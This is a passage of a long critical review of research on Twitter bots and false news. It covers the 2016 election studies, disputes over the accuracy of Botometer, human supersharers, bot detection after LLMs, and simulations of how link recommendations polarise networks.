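These explanations are hard to tell apart because all 1,000 stories had gone viral. To show that early sharing by bots helps a story spread, the researchers would have needed to compare these stories with similar ones that didn't go viral. If bots had also shared those early, their early sharing would tell us little about why the viral stories succeeded.

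### Mentioning people with many followers

Twitter normally notifies an account when another user mentions it in a tweet. Bots seem to have used this to put articles in front of prominent people. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false Infowars story that illegal immigrants had cast three million votes.

For a more systematic test, Shao and colleagues collected tweets that linked to one of the viral stories and mentioned or replied to somebody. They sorted the senders into three groups by bot score and compared the follower counts of the people each group mentioned. All three groups tended to mention popular people, but the group with the highest bot scores mentioned people with the most followers.

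The researchers suggest that operators want a story to look widely shared, hoping that a famous target will pass it on. One retweet from someone with millions of followers could reach more people than thousands from bots. But the test measured whom the bots mentioned, not whether those people then shared the article. Prominent people get a great many mentions and presumably ignore most of them. To measure success, the researchers would have had to compare how often targets shared the article after a bot mentioned them with how often similar people shared it without such a mention.

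Christian Grimme, a researcher at the University of Münster, pointed out in the Science Media Center's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation* that human trolls can use the strategies in the paper just as well as bots.

### People who retweeted bots

The best evidence that bots reached people comes from retweets. People did most of the retweeting of low-credibility articles, and Shao and colleagues found that they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. Bessi and Ferrara found much the same for election tweets in general, though people replied to bots far less often than to one another.

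This shows that some people saw bots' posts and chose to share them. It doesn't show that they mistook the bots for humans, since someone who likes a headline may share it without looking at the account. They might also have shared the same article from another account if the bot had never existed.

Shao and colleagues went further and argued that bots set off additional human sharing. For each article they compared the number of tweets from likely bots with the number from likely humans. The relationship they describe has this form:

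human tweets = c × (bot tweets)ᵏ

Among fact-checks, an article with twice as many bot tweets had about twice as many human tweets. Among low-credibility articles, human tweets grew faster than bot tweets, which the researchers call a signature of amplification by bots. As an invented example, if human tweets grew in proportion to bot tweets raised to the power 1.2, an article with twice as many bot tweets would have 2.3 times as many human tweets.

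But the pattern could easily arise without amplification. Suppose bots tweet every article from a certain site between 20 and 40 times, depending on how many bots are running that day, while people ignore the dull articles and share the sensational ones thousands of times. The number of human tweets per article would then vary far more than the number of bot tweets. If bots favoured the sensational articles even slightly, the curve would bend upwards even though the bots had influenced nobody. The contrast with fact-checks is only weak evidence of amplification, because bots posted so few fact-checks.

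In the same data, bots posted a smaller share of the tweets about the most viral articles than about less popular ones. Bots may have started the spread of the viral articles before people took over, or they may have tweeted nearly all the articles and people shared the ones they liked.

### Taking the bots out of the network

Bots look most important in a test that network scientists call dismantling. Shao and colleagues built a network of the accounts that had retweeted, or been the source of, a low-credibility link before the election. The network had 227,363 accounts in the published paper and 630,368 in the earlier version. They then deleted accounts one at a time and recorded how many retweets and different articles were left.

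The test compares different orders of deleting accounts. One run started with the accounts that others had retweeted most, another with the accounts that had retweeted others most, and a third with the accounts that had the highest bot scores.

Deleting the most retweeted accounts, which were mostly not bots, disrupted the network most. Deleting accounts by bot score was the second most effective way to reduce the number of articles, and it also worked well at reducing total retweets once about 10% of the accounts were gone. Science News reported that removing the 10,000 accounts most likely to be bots, about 4% of the network, cut retweets by roughly 70%. Shao and colleagues concluded that disconnecting a small percentage of likely bots could virtually eliminate the links.

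That conclusion is too strong. If 50 people retweeted an article from a bot, the calculation removes all 50 retweets along with the bot, which assumes that none of those people would have come across the article anywhere else. This may be about right for an obscure article that only bots posted, but it surely isn't for the occult-ritual story, which had 30,000 tweets. Operators could also replace deleted bots with new ones.

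The calculation also exaggerates the importance of bots that post links and understates that of bots that retweet them. Twitter's data connect every retweet to the account that first posted the tweet, even if the user saw it through someone else's retweet. If a person posts a false story, a bot retweets it and the bot's followers retweet it from the bot, all of those retweets count as retweets of the person. Deleting the bot therefore removes only the bot's own retweet.

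Deleting 10% of the accounts may also have removed some that the researchers' own cut-off classed as human. If bots were as common in this network as in the random sample, they made up only about 6% of it.

*#DebateNight* (2018) used a different method and found that bots had more influence. It studied 1.5 million Twitter users during the first presidential debate of 2016 and estimated that bots were 2.5 times more influential than humans, measured by how much a user contributed to chains of retweets. Twitter doesn't disclose those chains, so the study used a model to infer them from the timing of tweets and features of the users. The two results are compatible because most people on Twitter get hardly any retweets, so an average bot can be more influential than an average person even though the most influential users are politicians, celebrities and journalists.

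### Why false news outran the truth

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), mainly studied whether false news spreads differently from true news, and considered bots as a possible explanation.

The researchers used claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. People on Twitter often answer a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check, so the researchers searched for such replies from 2006 to 2016, traced each one to the tweet it answered, and collected that tweet's retweets. They then looked for other tweets with the same link, picture or text. They ended up with about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and its retweets, from 2,448 rumours.

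False news spread further and faster than true news. True news took about six times as long as false news to reach 1,500 people. The odds that a user would retweet a false claim were about 70% higher than for a true one, even after the researchers controlled for the poster's follower count, activity and account age.

Bots could have caused false news to spread more than true news if they mainly promoted falsehoods. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore ran their main analysis without any account that scored 0.5 or more on an earlier version of Botometer, which excluded 13.2% of accounts. When they put those accounts back, bots were slightly more common in false cascades (14.0% of accounts) than in true ones (10.0%), and their presence made both kinds of cascade larger. False news still spread more than true news whether or not the analysis included bots.

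They repeated the analysis with other definitions of a bot. The table shows how much the average cascade size fell each time. These are averages of the logarithm of size, which keeps a few very large cascades from dominating the result, so a fall of 26% doesn't mean 26% fewer retweets.

| What the researchers removed | False news | True news |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts scoring 0.5 or more (13% of accounts) | −26% | −24% |
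| The same accounts, and every cascade a bot had started | −43% | −40% |
| Accounts above a cut-off of 0.4 (27%) | −58% | −44% |
| Accounts above a cut-off of 0.3 (54%) | −67% | −52% |
| Accounts that a second detector identified (11%) | −30% | −37% |

The top two rows support the conclusion people remember, that bots accelerated true and false news about equally. The other rows fit it less well. False news lost considerably more than true news with the looser cut-offs, and less than true news with the second detector.

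False news spread further than true news in every row, though the gap shrinks. With all accounts included, the average for false news was 70% higher than for true news. At the loosest cut-off, which removed more than half of all accounts, it was only 19% higher. This suggests that accounts with middling scores contributed a good part of the gap. It does not prove that bots caused the gap, because a cut-off that loose must also remove a great many people. Some of the accounts with middling scores could be cyborgs, and others may be people who tweet in an odd way.

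Vosoughi and colleagues think people prefer false news because it is more novel. False claims differed more than true ones from what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise. The researchers don't claim to have proved that novelty causes retweets. Deb Roy, one of the three researchers, said in Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018) that it was somewhat surprising that bots "didn't play a starring role". Filippo Menczer, who worked on the Shao study, warned in the same article against underestimating bots.

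### How both findings can hold

The two universities' announcements seem to contradict each other. MIT News' *Study* reported that humans, not bots, were primarily responsible for spreading misleading information. The Indiana group's announcement, from CNetS, was titled *Twitter bots play disproportionate role spreading misinformation*.

Most of the conflict goes away once bots' share of a false story's retweets is separated from the story's lead over true ones. Suppose that without bots a false story would get 300 retweets and a true one 150, and that bots add a third to each, bringing them to 400 and 200. Bots then account for a quarter of the false story's retweets, which is a lot for a small number of accounts, but the false story would have twice as many retweets as the true one even without them. Shao and colleagues were measuring something like the bots' share, while Vosoughi and colleagues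 were explaining why false stories spread more than true ones.

The two studies also covered different stories. The MIT data include only claims that fact-checkers investigated, and fact-checkers tend to pick claims that people are already talking about. The Indiana data include everything that 120 websites published in ten months, most of which no fact-checker checked. Bots could well account for much of the traffic to thousands of obscure articles but little of the traffic to a famous hoax. This fits the finding that the share of tweets from bots falls among the most viral articles.

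The two groups also compared false news with different things. The MIT group used true claims that fact-checkers had confirmed, while the Indiana group used the fact-checks themselves, which are an unusual kind of article with a small audience. Neither group's main analysis compared false news with ordinary reporting.

Shao and colleagues also attribute the different results to the MIT study not considering bots that reshare links first posted by people, but this isn't quite right. Vosoughi and colleagues removed all accounts they had identified as bots, apparently including those that had only retweeted. Their analysis still includes the effect of those bots on other people. If a person posts a false story, 500 bots retweet it, and 200 people share it because it now looks popular, removing the bots takes out the 500 retweets but keeps the 200 shares. The stricter test in the second row of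 the table wouldn't catch this either, because it discards a whole cascade only if a bot started it.

The objection is sound in a narrower form, and it matters because making a person's post look popular is one of the main things an operator might want bots to do. But the Indiana study didn't measure that effect either. The faster growth of human tweets and the study's early-sharing result are both consistent with it, but neither identifies the 200 people who would otherwise have scrolled past.

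A later paper, *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources in a controversial online debate*, reviews studies of bots in several settings and notes that the results depend strongly on the case. Some researchers found many bots but only a limited effect on the conversation.

### Spread without bots, views and belief

Nobody knows how far the stories of 2016 would have spread without bots. Twitter could have found out by taking a few thousand new articles, blocking likely bots from sharing a randomly chosen half of them, and comparing how many people shared the articles in each half. Outside researchers couldn't run that experiment and had to rely on the record of what happened.

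It is just as unclear how many people saw the bots' tweets. Both studies count tweets and retweets, so a tweet from a bot with no human followers counts the same as one from a celebrity with millions. The bots' share of views could therefore be far below 31%, or higher if they were good at getting prominent people to share what they posted. Lisa-Maria Neudert of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out in the Science Media Center's collection of comments that Twitter made some tweets less visible without removing them from researchers' data, so some tweets that bots promoted may have reached hardly anyone.

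There is also little sign that the bots concentrated on the voters who mattered most. In the earlier version of their paper, Shao and colleagues looked at 793,909 tweets from likely bots whose profiles named a US state. They expected that an operator trying to sway the result might make bots appear to come from closely contested states, but bot activity was slightly higher, relative to normal Twitter traffic, in states where forecasters expected a wide margin. A profile's location is easy to fake and is a poor guide to who reads the tweets, so this result rules out only one crude form of targeting.

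Neither study measured whether people believed the stories, and a retweet doesn't show that someone did. Ferrara, who had helped start the effort to count election bots, told Science News that more work was needed to find out whether such exposure had affected people's beliefs or votes.

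## The dispute over bot detection and the role of human spreaders

Both of the main studies of false news in 2016 relied on Botometer to separate bots from people. Critics have argued for years that many of the accounts it flagged belonged to people. If they are right, people posted some of the 31% of low-credibility tweets attributed to bots.

### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer went online in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) describe it in *BotOrNot* as a service that evaluates how similar an account is to known social bots. To build it, the researchers needed accounts already labelled as bot or human. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) list in *Botometer 101* the 14 collections of labelled accounts behind version 4, which contain about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans. Nearly half of the bots come from one collection of spam accounts, and the humans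 include almost 6,000 celebrities.

The software describes each account with more than 1,000 numbers, called features, which cover its profile, its friends, the timing of its posts, and the wording and mood of its latest 200 tweets. A program then builds a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts an account through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether it follows far more people than follow it, and ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". The program picks questions that separate the accounts labelled as bots from those labelled as humans.

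In the early versions, the bot score was the share of trees that classified an account as more like the labelled bots. A score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot, although Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Bots* that users very often read it that way. Version 4 uses a separate forest for each type of bot and combines the results, but the score still runs from 0 to 1.

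When Botometer version 4 scores a random labelled bot and a random labelled human from its own training collections, it gives the bot the higher score about 99% of the time. New kinds of account are harder to classify. Many classifiers trained on one collection did much worse when researchers tested them on another, and Yang, Varol and colleagues note that some did worse than a coin toss.

### What a cut-off does

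To count bots, a researcher has to pick a score above which an account counts as a bot. The usual threshold is 0.5, though published studies have used thresholds from 0.43 to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, an account that scores 0.51 is counted the same as one that scores 0.99.

The choice of cut-off score can reverse a result. *Botometer 101* compares tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple's shares. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets when the cut-off was 0.5, but a smaller share when it was 0.7. Many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

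The dispute over bot detection became public in 2022, when Elon Musk challenged Twitter's bot numbers while buying the company. Twitter said that fewer than 5% of its accounts were bots, according to *How many bots are on Twitter?* (Yang and Menczer, 2022). Musk's team used Botometer and got 33% of "visible accounts". Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, told the BBC that the 33% "doesn't mean anything", according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

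### Rare bots and false alarms

Even a decent classifier produces many false alarms when bots are rare. If 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, a classifier that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans will flag 400 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 humans. That makes 875 flagged accounts, or 8.75% of the total, and only about 46% of them are bots.

An estimate of the bots' share of posts can be further off than an estimate of their share of accounts, because it also depends on how much the wrongly flagged people post. Suppose each bot posts 30 times and most people post 10 times, but the 475 wrongly flagged people are enthusiasts who post 60 times each. The bots then write 11% of all posts, but the flagged accounts write 30%, so the study would greatly overstate the bots' share. Now suppose the classifier makes the same number of mistakes, but the 475 people barely use the site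 and post once each. The bots then write 14% of posts and the flagged accounts only 12%, so the study would slightly understate the bots' share.

Botometer's makers tried to deal with rarity by adding a second number in version 3, the complete automation probability. It uses Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | score) = P(score | bot) × P(bot) / P(score)

Here P(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots, which version 3 assumes is 15%. In the example above, raising this share from 5% to 15% would raise the share of flagged accounts that are really bots from 46% to 74%.

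Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object that this is circular. Researchers use the scores to find out how common bots are, but they must already know that to interpret the scores. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the 15% came from an earlier version of the same classifier, and that nobody had checked those results by hand.

The terms in this debate are easy to mix up. Even *Botometer 101* describes a cut-off at which 10% of the flagged accounts are human as having a false positive rate of 10%, but that term normally means the share of humans who are flagged. In the example, only 5% of humans are flagged, yet 54% of the flagged accounts are human.

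### Tests on accounts of a known type

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Most of the bots were openly labelled ones from an online directory. The researchers also added a mixed collection labelled by Botometer's developers, and recorded scores for the resulting 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

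Botometer rated a random bot as more bot-like than a random human 85% of the time, well below the 94% its makers reported for an earlier version. It did better when the humans were American politicians (93%) than when they were German politicians (77%).

They then reweighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots and applied the strict cut-off of 0.76 used in a study of German politics. Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. When the only humans in the data were German politicians, it missed about 90% of the bots, and 76% of the flagged accounts were human. False alarms therefore don't necessarily make the estimated share of bots too high. In the full data, Botometer would have flagged only about 5% of accounts when the true share of bots was 15%, even though many of the flagged accounts were human.

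Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the bots from the directory scored above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others, compared with 0.6% of the American politicians.

Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians it had flagged did use automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 and found only one who did, a politician whose Facebook posts went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. Still, the test's samples of politicians and self-declared bots don't represent people and bots in general. The test also used version 3 of Botometer, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 is better.

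### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil also began by testing Botometer on accounts known to belong to humans. At the usual cut-off, it flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018. A year later it flagged only 0.4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's makers had added these accounts to its training data. Its accuracy did not improve in the same way for other groups. In May 2019 it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa.

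Their more useful test looked at accounts that Botometer flagged in the kind of setting researchers study. Keller and Klinger's *Social Bots in Election Campaigns* (2019) had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated this in May 2019 with the same cut-off of 0.76, and Botometer flagged 52% of 521,991 followers. They read the tweets and conversations of every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in total, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough for a score close to the maximum.

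Gallwitz and Kreil got a second list from Dunn and colleagues, who had counted 197,971 bots among roughly five million accounts that tweeted about vaccines. They took every 1,500th account on this list. Of these 132 accounts, 11 no longer existed, and 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation, including those of a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The remaining five used some automation, for instance to post Dutch research jobs, and none of them spread criticism of vaccines.

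Other studies have also found few bots among the accounts Botometer flagged. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of the mask debate in which researchers checked 500 random accounts by hand. Botometer had flagged 29 of them, and none of those 29 was a bot. In a study of opinions about vaccines, only one of the 68 accounts with high Botometer scores was automated.

Gallwitz and Kreil say they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, and conclude that the best guess for the number following German parties is zero. This goes too far, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be several thousand bots among the 270,572 accounts that Botometer flagged.

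### The reply from Botometer's makers

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) answered at length in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Two of them, Yang and Menczer, had worked on Botometer, and *Botometer 101* had already accused unnamed critics of cherry-picking and attacking straw men.

Some of their objections are good. Gallwitz and Kreil used a different detection model and a different set of accounts from Keller and Klinger, so their 52% is weak evidence about whether the original 9.9% was right. Accounts of public figures are a poor test because staff often run them through special software. Botometer's failure also doesn't show that every detection method fails, since some methods detect groups of accounts that act alike rather than classifying accounts individually.

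Other objections are weaker. Cresci and colleagues criticize Gallwitz and Kreil for inspecting only 0.04% of the flagged party followers, but a sample's precision depends on how many accounts it contains, not on its share of the total. Cresci and colleagues also object to the treatment of suspended accounts, which is a fair concern because Twitter presumably removed bots more often than people. But even if all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample had been bots, 88% of the sample would still have been human.

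Much of the dispute is about what counts as a bot. Cresci and colleagues count any partly automated account, and object that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts as human even when apps posted for them. Under that definition, some of Botometer's apparent mistakes are correct classifications. But a count based on it doesn't help much with the question of disinformation, because it includes accounts that don't deceive anybody, such as a local party branch's account that automatically sends its Instagram pictures to Twitter.

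The two camps agree more on what researchers should do next. Cresci and colleagues recommend that researchers check some of the labels by hand every time, publish their lists of accounts where they can, and try several cut-offs. The critics want most of the same things.

### The few people who share most false news

Researchers can also study accounts known to belong to real people. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) studied 16,442 Twitter accounts that they had matched to voter registration records. About 16 of these voters, or 0.1%, shared nearly 80% of the links to fake news sources. The study also estimated exposure from what the accounts each voter followed had posted, and found that 1% of the voters accounted for 80% of it.

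An account matched to a registered voter can still post some tweets automatically. Grinberg and colleagues thought many of their heaviest sharers were probably cyborgs, which are partly automated accounts run by people.

In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied a far larger sample of 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election. Of these voters, 2,107 (0.3%) shared 80% of the fake news, and they reached 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter. Women, older people and Republicans were overrepresented among them. Their activity didn't look automated, and they seem to have retweeted persistently by hand.

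These two studies show that a small number of determined people can do what commentators often attribute to bots, but they can't establish that bots did less. Invented people aren't on the electoral roll, so they couldn't have been included in the sample.

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, compared bots with human accounts in millions of tweets about the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence and the yellow vest protests in France. They used machine learning to identify likely bots. Verified accounts, which at the time mostly belonged to public figures and news organisations, were much more visible than bots, but bots attracted more attention than unverified human accounts. This fits the *#DebateNight* result. However, if the classifier mistook busy, widely retweeted people for bots, that could explain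 some of the pattern.

Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information*, came closest to measuring exposure. They identified which of 21 million vaccine tweets from 2017 to 2019 came from accounts that 53,188 American Twitter users followed. The median user could have seen 757 of these tweets, including 27 that were critical of vaccines and none that came from bots. About 2% of the users retweeted a bot's tweet about vaccines.

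Dunn and colleagues' finding of low exposure to bots holds up well even though most of the accounts they counted as bots were probably people, because removing those accounts would lower the measured exposure further. However, they could have underestimated exposure if Botometer scored some bots as human.

### What is left of the 2016 findings

The estimate of 400,000 bots in the election debate was a count of accounts that scored above a cut-off, and without a check by hand there isn't much reason to believe the number.

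The 31% figure from Shao and colleagues is only slightly more reliable. They flagged 54 of 915 accounts as bots, or 5.9%. In the mask debate, Botometer flagged 5.8% of accounts, and every one was a person, so the 54 could include a great many people. The volume of their posts doesn't prove they were bots either. They averaged 66 low-credibility links each over ten months, or about one every five days, which a keen partisan could easily post. Christian Grimme also noted in the Science Media Center's collection of comments that Botometer takes the content of posts into account, so it may have scored some accounts as bots because of the kind of thing they shared.

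Timing is one good reason to think the labels weren't just noise. Accounts with high Botometer scores were most common in the first few seconds after a story appeared, and then their share dropped. If Botometer had picked accounts at random, their share would have stayed the same. Some of these accounts must have been faster than people usually are, but they could include a website's own automatic feed, which nobody would call a social bot.

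Without the bot labels, the finding is that about 6% of the accounts posted 31% of the links. It is unclear how many of these accounts were bots. The true share of links from bots could be a few per cent or above 31%, since Botometer also misses bots.

The MIT result is much less vulnerable to this problem. If the accounts that Vosoughi and colleagues removed as bots were really people, the study lost some valid data, but false news still travelled further than true news among the people who remained. Bots that they failed to remove are the bigger concern, but the difference held at every cut-off they tried.

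### Bots and people since 2020

*It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues, 2026) studied how supporters of the Iranian government tried to suppress the #MahsaAmini protest movement on Twitter in the autumn of 2022. Five people read the profiles and tweets instead of using a classifier. Among 10,308 users whose tweets had passed 1,000 likes in a day, they found 1,388 who supported the government. They judged 84% of these supporters as probably not part of a coordinated campaign and only 4% as fake. Insults (almost 40%) were a far more common tactic than false information (about 8%).

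However, the threshold of 1,000 likes favours well-known people, so the study would have missed a bot that replied to protesters or supplied some of those likes. Kermani and colleagues also describe ordinary accounts copying prominent people's tweets word for word. They believe that someone organised much of the activity, though both people and bots can follow instructions.

Bots look more important in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, by Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), who searched Twitter for 81 false claims about cancer, such as that cannabis cures it. They used a text classifier to find the tweets that supported a claim, which left about 181,000 from 2011 to 2021. They scored the accounts with Botometer and averaged the results over cut-offs from 2.5 to 4 on its five-point scale. Bots made up 48.5% of the accounts and 59.1% of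 the activity.

They then looked for lasting changes after Twitter began three policies: removing malicious accounts in 2017, reducing the visibility of others in 2018, and labelling misleading posts in 2020.

| Policy | Number of bots | Activity of bots | Number and activity of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −84% | −98% | No significant change |
| Reduced visibility | −87% | −86% | No significant change |
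| Labels and information | −72% | No significant change | No significant change |

If this is right, platforms can remove bots fairly well by banning them, but have had little effect on people who believe in miracle cures. That is plausible, because a ban doesn't change what someone believes.

But Botometer could have created part of the decline. It scores an account on its most recent tweets and tends to give inactive accounts high scores. If accounts were scored years later, someone who tweeted about a cancer cure in 2013 and then left Twitter would be more likely to look like a bot than someone who tweeted about it in 2021. There would then be fewer flagged accounts towards the end of the decade even if Twitter had done nothing. Karami and colleagues also had no score for a third of the accounts, many of which Twitter had suspended. They did not compare Twitter with a platform that lacked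 the policies, so anything else that changed on Twitter around those dates could have contributed to the decline.

### Detection when software writes well

Botometer dates from a time when bots wrote badly or repeated themselves. Yang, Varol and colleagues report that one of the best clues to an old-fashioned spam bot was how much its use of adjectives varied from tweet to tweet. Large language models can write a new, fluent post every time. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, argues that methods based on wording may therefore work less well, and recommends looking at accounts' behaviour and connections instead. This could, for example, reveal fifty accounts that post the same claim within ten minutes, even if each words it differently.

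Researchers now have less data for studying bots. Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, after Musk bought the company, and Yang, Varol and colleagues report that many projects stopped or paused.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) still analyses wording but doesn't rely on single posts. Grimme used a GPT model to write messages, mixed them into real Twitter data, and tested several programs for recognising machine-written text. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. The method then adds up that program's results by user, period and topic, and looks for clusters.

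Checking many posts from the same account reduces the problem of false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, one flagged post is weak evidence, but a person who writes 20 posts should have about one flagged. Having 15 of the 20 flagged by chance is very unlikely. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, and they may not be. Someone who writes stiff, formal English, perhaps as a second language, could be flagged repeatedly.

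The method found the campaigns that Grimme had planted. In real data from the 2024 US election, it found growing amounts of machine-written text and signs of coordination, but there is no known answer to check these results against. Machine-written text also doesn't imply a bot, because many people have a chatbot write their posts and then publish them themselves.

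## Whether bots and link recommendations make networks more polarised

A campaign can do harm without convincing anyone of a new story, for instance by pushing people who already disagree further apart. Critics who say that bots polarise a network usually mean this, but polarisation can be a division in people's opinions or in their connections.

A simple measure of how polarised opinions are is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's view lies from the average. Suppose six people rate a policy from −3 (strongly against) to 3 (strongly in favour). The standard deviation is 2 if three answer −2 and three answer 2, and 0 if all six answer 2.

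A simple measure of division in connections is the share of links that join people in the same camp, which was 74% among the aNobii users who quarrelled over lajello. The opinions of the six people above would have a standard deviation of 2 whether they linked only to people who agree with them or only to people who don't. Evidence that bots affect division in opinions is therefore not evidence that they affect division in connections, or vice versa.

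### Who follows a partisan bot

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Partisanship Dramatically Increases Social Tie Formation in a Twitter Field Experiment*, tested whether people prefer to connect with strangers from their own party. They made four Democratic and four Republican bots that looked human and retweeted prominent accounts on their own side. The bots followed 842 users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News. The researchers inferred each user's party from the websites they shared, and randomly assigned each user a bot from the same party or the other one.

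Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot from their own party as one from the other party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. How strongly partisan the bot's profile was made no clear difference, and Democrats and Republicans were equally selective.

The bots differed only in their politics, so politics must have caused the gap. Data on existing friendships can't isolate the effect of politics, because friends who vote alike often also share a town, an age group or a job. But people who retweet partisan news channels probably care more about party than most users do, so the gap may be smaller among other users.

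Two larger experiments, reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024), found the same preference and also recorded who blocked the bots. The second experiment covered about 4,000 users and included politically neutral bots. The published differences imply that about 17% of users followed back a bot from their own party, 12% a neutral one and between 4% and 5% one from the other party. About 9% blocked a bot from the other party, compared with 2% for a neutral bot. At these rates, an openly partisan bot that approached users from the other party would get about two blocks for every follower.

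Democrats blocked Republican bots more often than Republicans blocked Democratic ones. This may have been a reaction to what the bots retweeted, because the difference was much smaller in a survey where participants saw only a profile.

An openly partisan bot will therefore gain followers mostly among people who already agree with it, which limits how many minds it can change. The researchers measured links to the bots, not links between people, so the experiments don't show that bots polarise networks. An operator who wanted to reach the other party could pose as a member of it.

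### How recommendations can split a network

A network can also split even if nobody in it minds disagreement. Santos, Lelkes and Levin showed this in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (2021), using a simulation where software recommends people who share many of a user's contacts, much as Facebook's friend suggestions do.

Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, built a more general model that includes this recommendation rule as a special case. In that case, each round has three steps:

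1. The software suggests one new contact to each user. The chance that it picks a particular stranger is proportional to the number of contacts the two share, raised to a power η, apart from a little random noise.
2. The user accepts the suggestion and drops an existing contact at random.
3. After everyone has had a turn, all users update their opinions at the same time.

The power η sets how much shared contacts matter. If η is 0, the software picks strangers at random. If η is 1, the software is three times as likely to pick someone who shares six contacts with the user as someone who shares two, and if η is 3, it is 27 times as likely.

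Opinions are numbers, with negative values for one side and positive values for the other, and they change by this rule:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × each contact's opinion)

The first term makes people slowly lose interest in a topic that nobody around them discusses. The second pulls them towards their contacts' side, and the tanh function limits how much any one extreme contact can influence them. If connections never change, or change at random, everyone in a connected network ends up on the same side, so any lasting division must come from the recommendations.

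In a network of two friend circles, each person might have nine contacts in their own circle and one in the other. Link-recommendation software nearly always suggests someone from the user's own circle, because they share many contacts. To make room for the new contact, the user drops an existing one at random, and about one time in ten it is the one in the other circle. The software is unlikely to suggest another from that circle as a replacement. After enough rounds, few or no links between the circles remain, and people hear little or nothing from the other side. If one circle began slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right, each can then settle firmly on its own side.

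Santos and colleagues call the resulting echo chambers inadvertent because nobody in the model avoided people with opposing views. They also tested a version in which some people move away from opposing views when they encounter them. In that version too, connecting people who had few contacts in common made opinions more moderate.

The split depends on the second step. Users in the model accept every suggestion, whereas only about 6% of the aNobii users acted on lajello's. They also lose an old contact for each new one they gain. Dantas Franco and colleagues justify this by people's limited attention, which is reasonable, but a neglected Facebook friend remains connected and may appear in the feed again. If users never dropped anyone, a connected network could not break apart, although links across the divide would become a smaller share of the total.

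Recommending friends of friends doesn't always divide people, even in simulations. Dantas Franco and colleagues combined it with recommendations based on similar opinions. Opinions polarised when either kind was strong enough. Recommendations based on similar opinions mostly split the network into two separate groups of about equal size, while those based on shared contacts split it into one large group and many small ones. But when recommendations already relied heavily on similar opinions, adding a weak preference for shared contacts kept the network in one piece and made views less extreme.

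*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) used a different model and found a worse outcome. Letting people link only to friends of friends increased polarisation and broke networks into many fragments, compared with letting them link to anyone who shared their opinion. Studies in this field often disagree in this way. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (2026) cites earlier work by Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that whether personalisation polarises people depends largely on the model's assumptions about how opinions change.

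The recommendation models described here cover a platform's software, not bots. A bot could still influence the recommendations, because any two people it befriends then share a contact. If it befriends people in only one circle, the software's suggestions will draw that circle closer together, whereas befriending people in both could help hold the network together. Since users mostly follow back bots from their own party, an openly partisan bot would probably tighten one circle. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real platform.

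### What a new account comes to see

Connections matter for disinformation partly because they determine what people see. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* using 15 bots they called drifters, which ran on Twitter from July to December 2019. The drifters couldn't interpret the content of posts. They became active at random times and posted, liked, retweeted, followed or unfollowed according to fixed probabilities.

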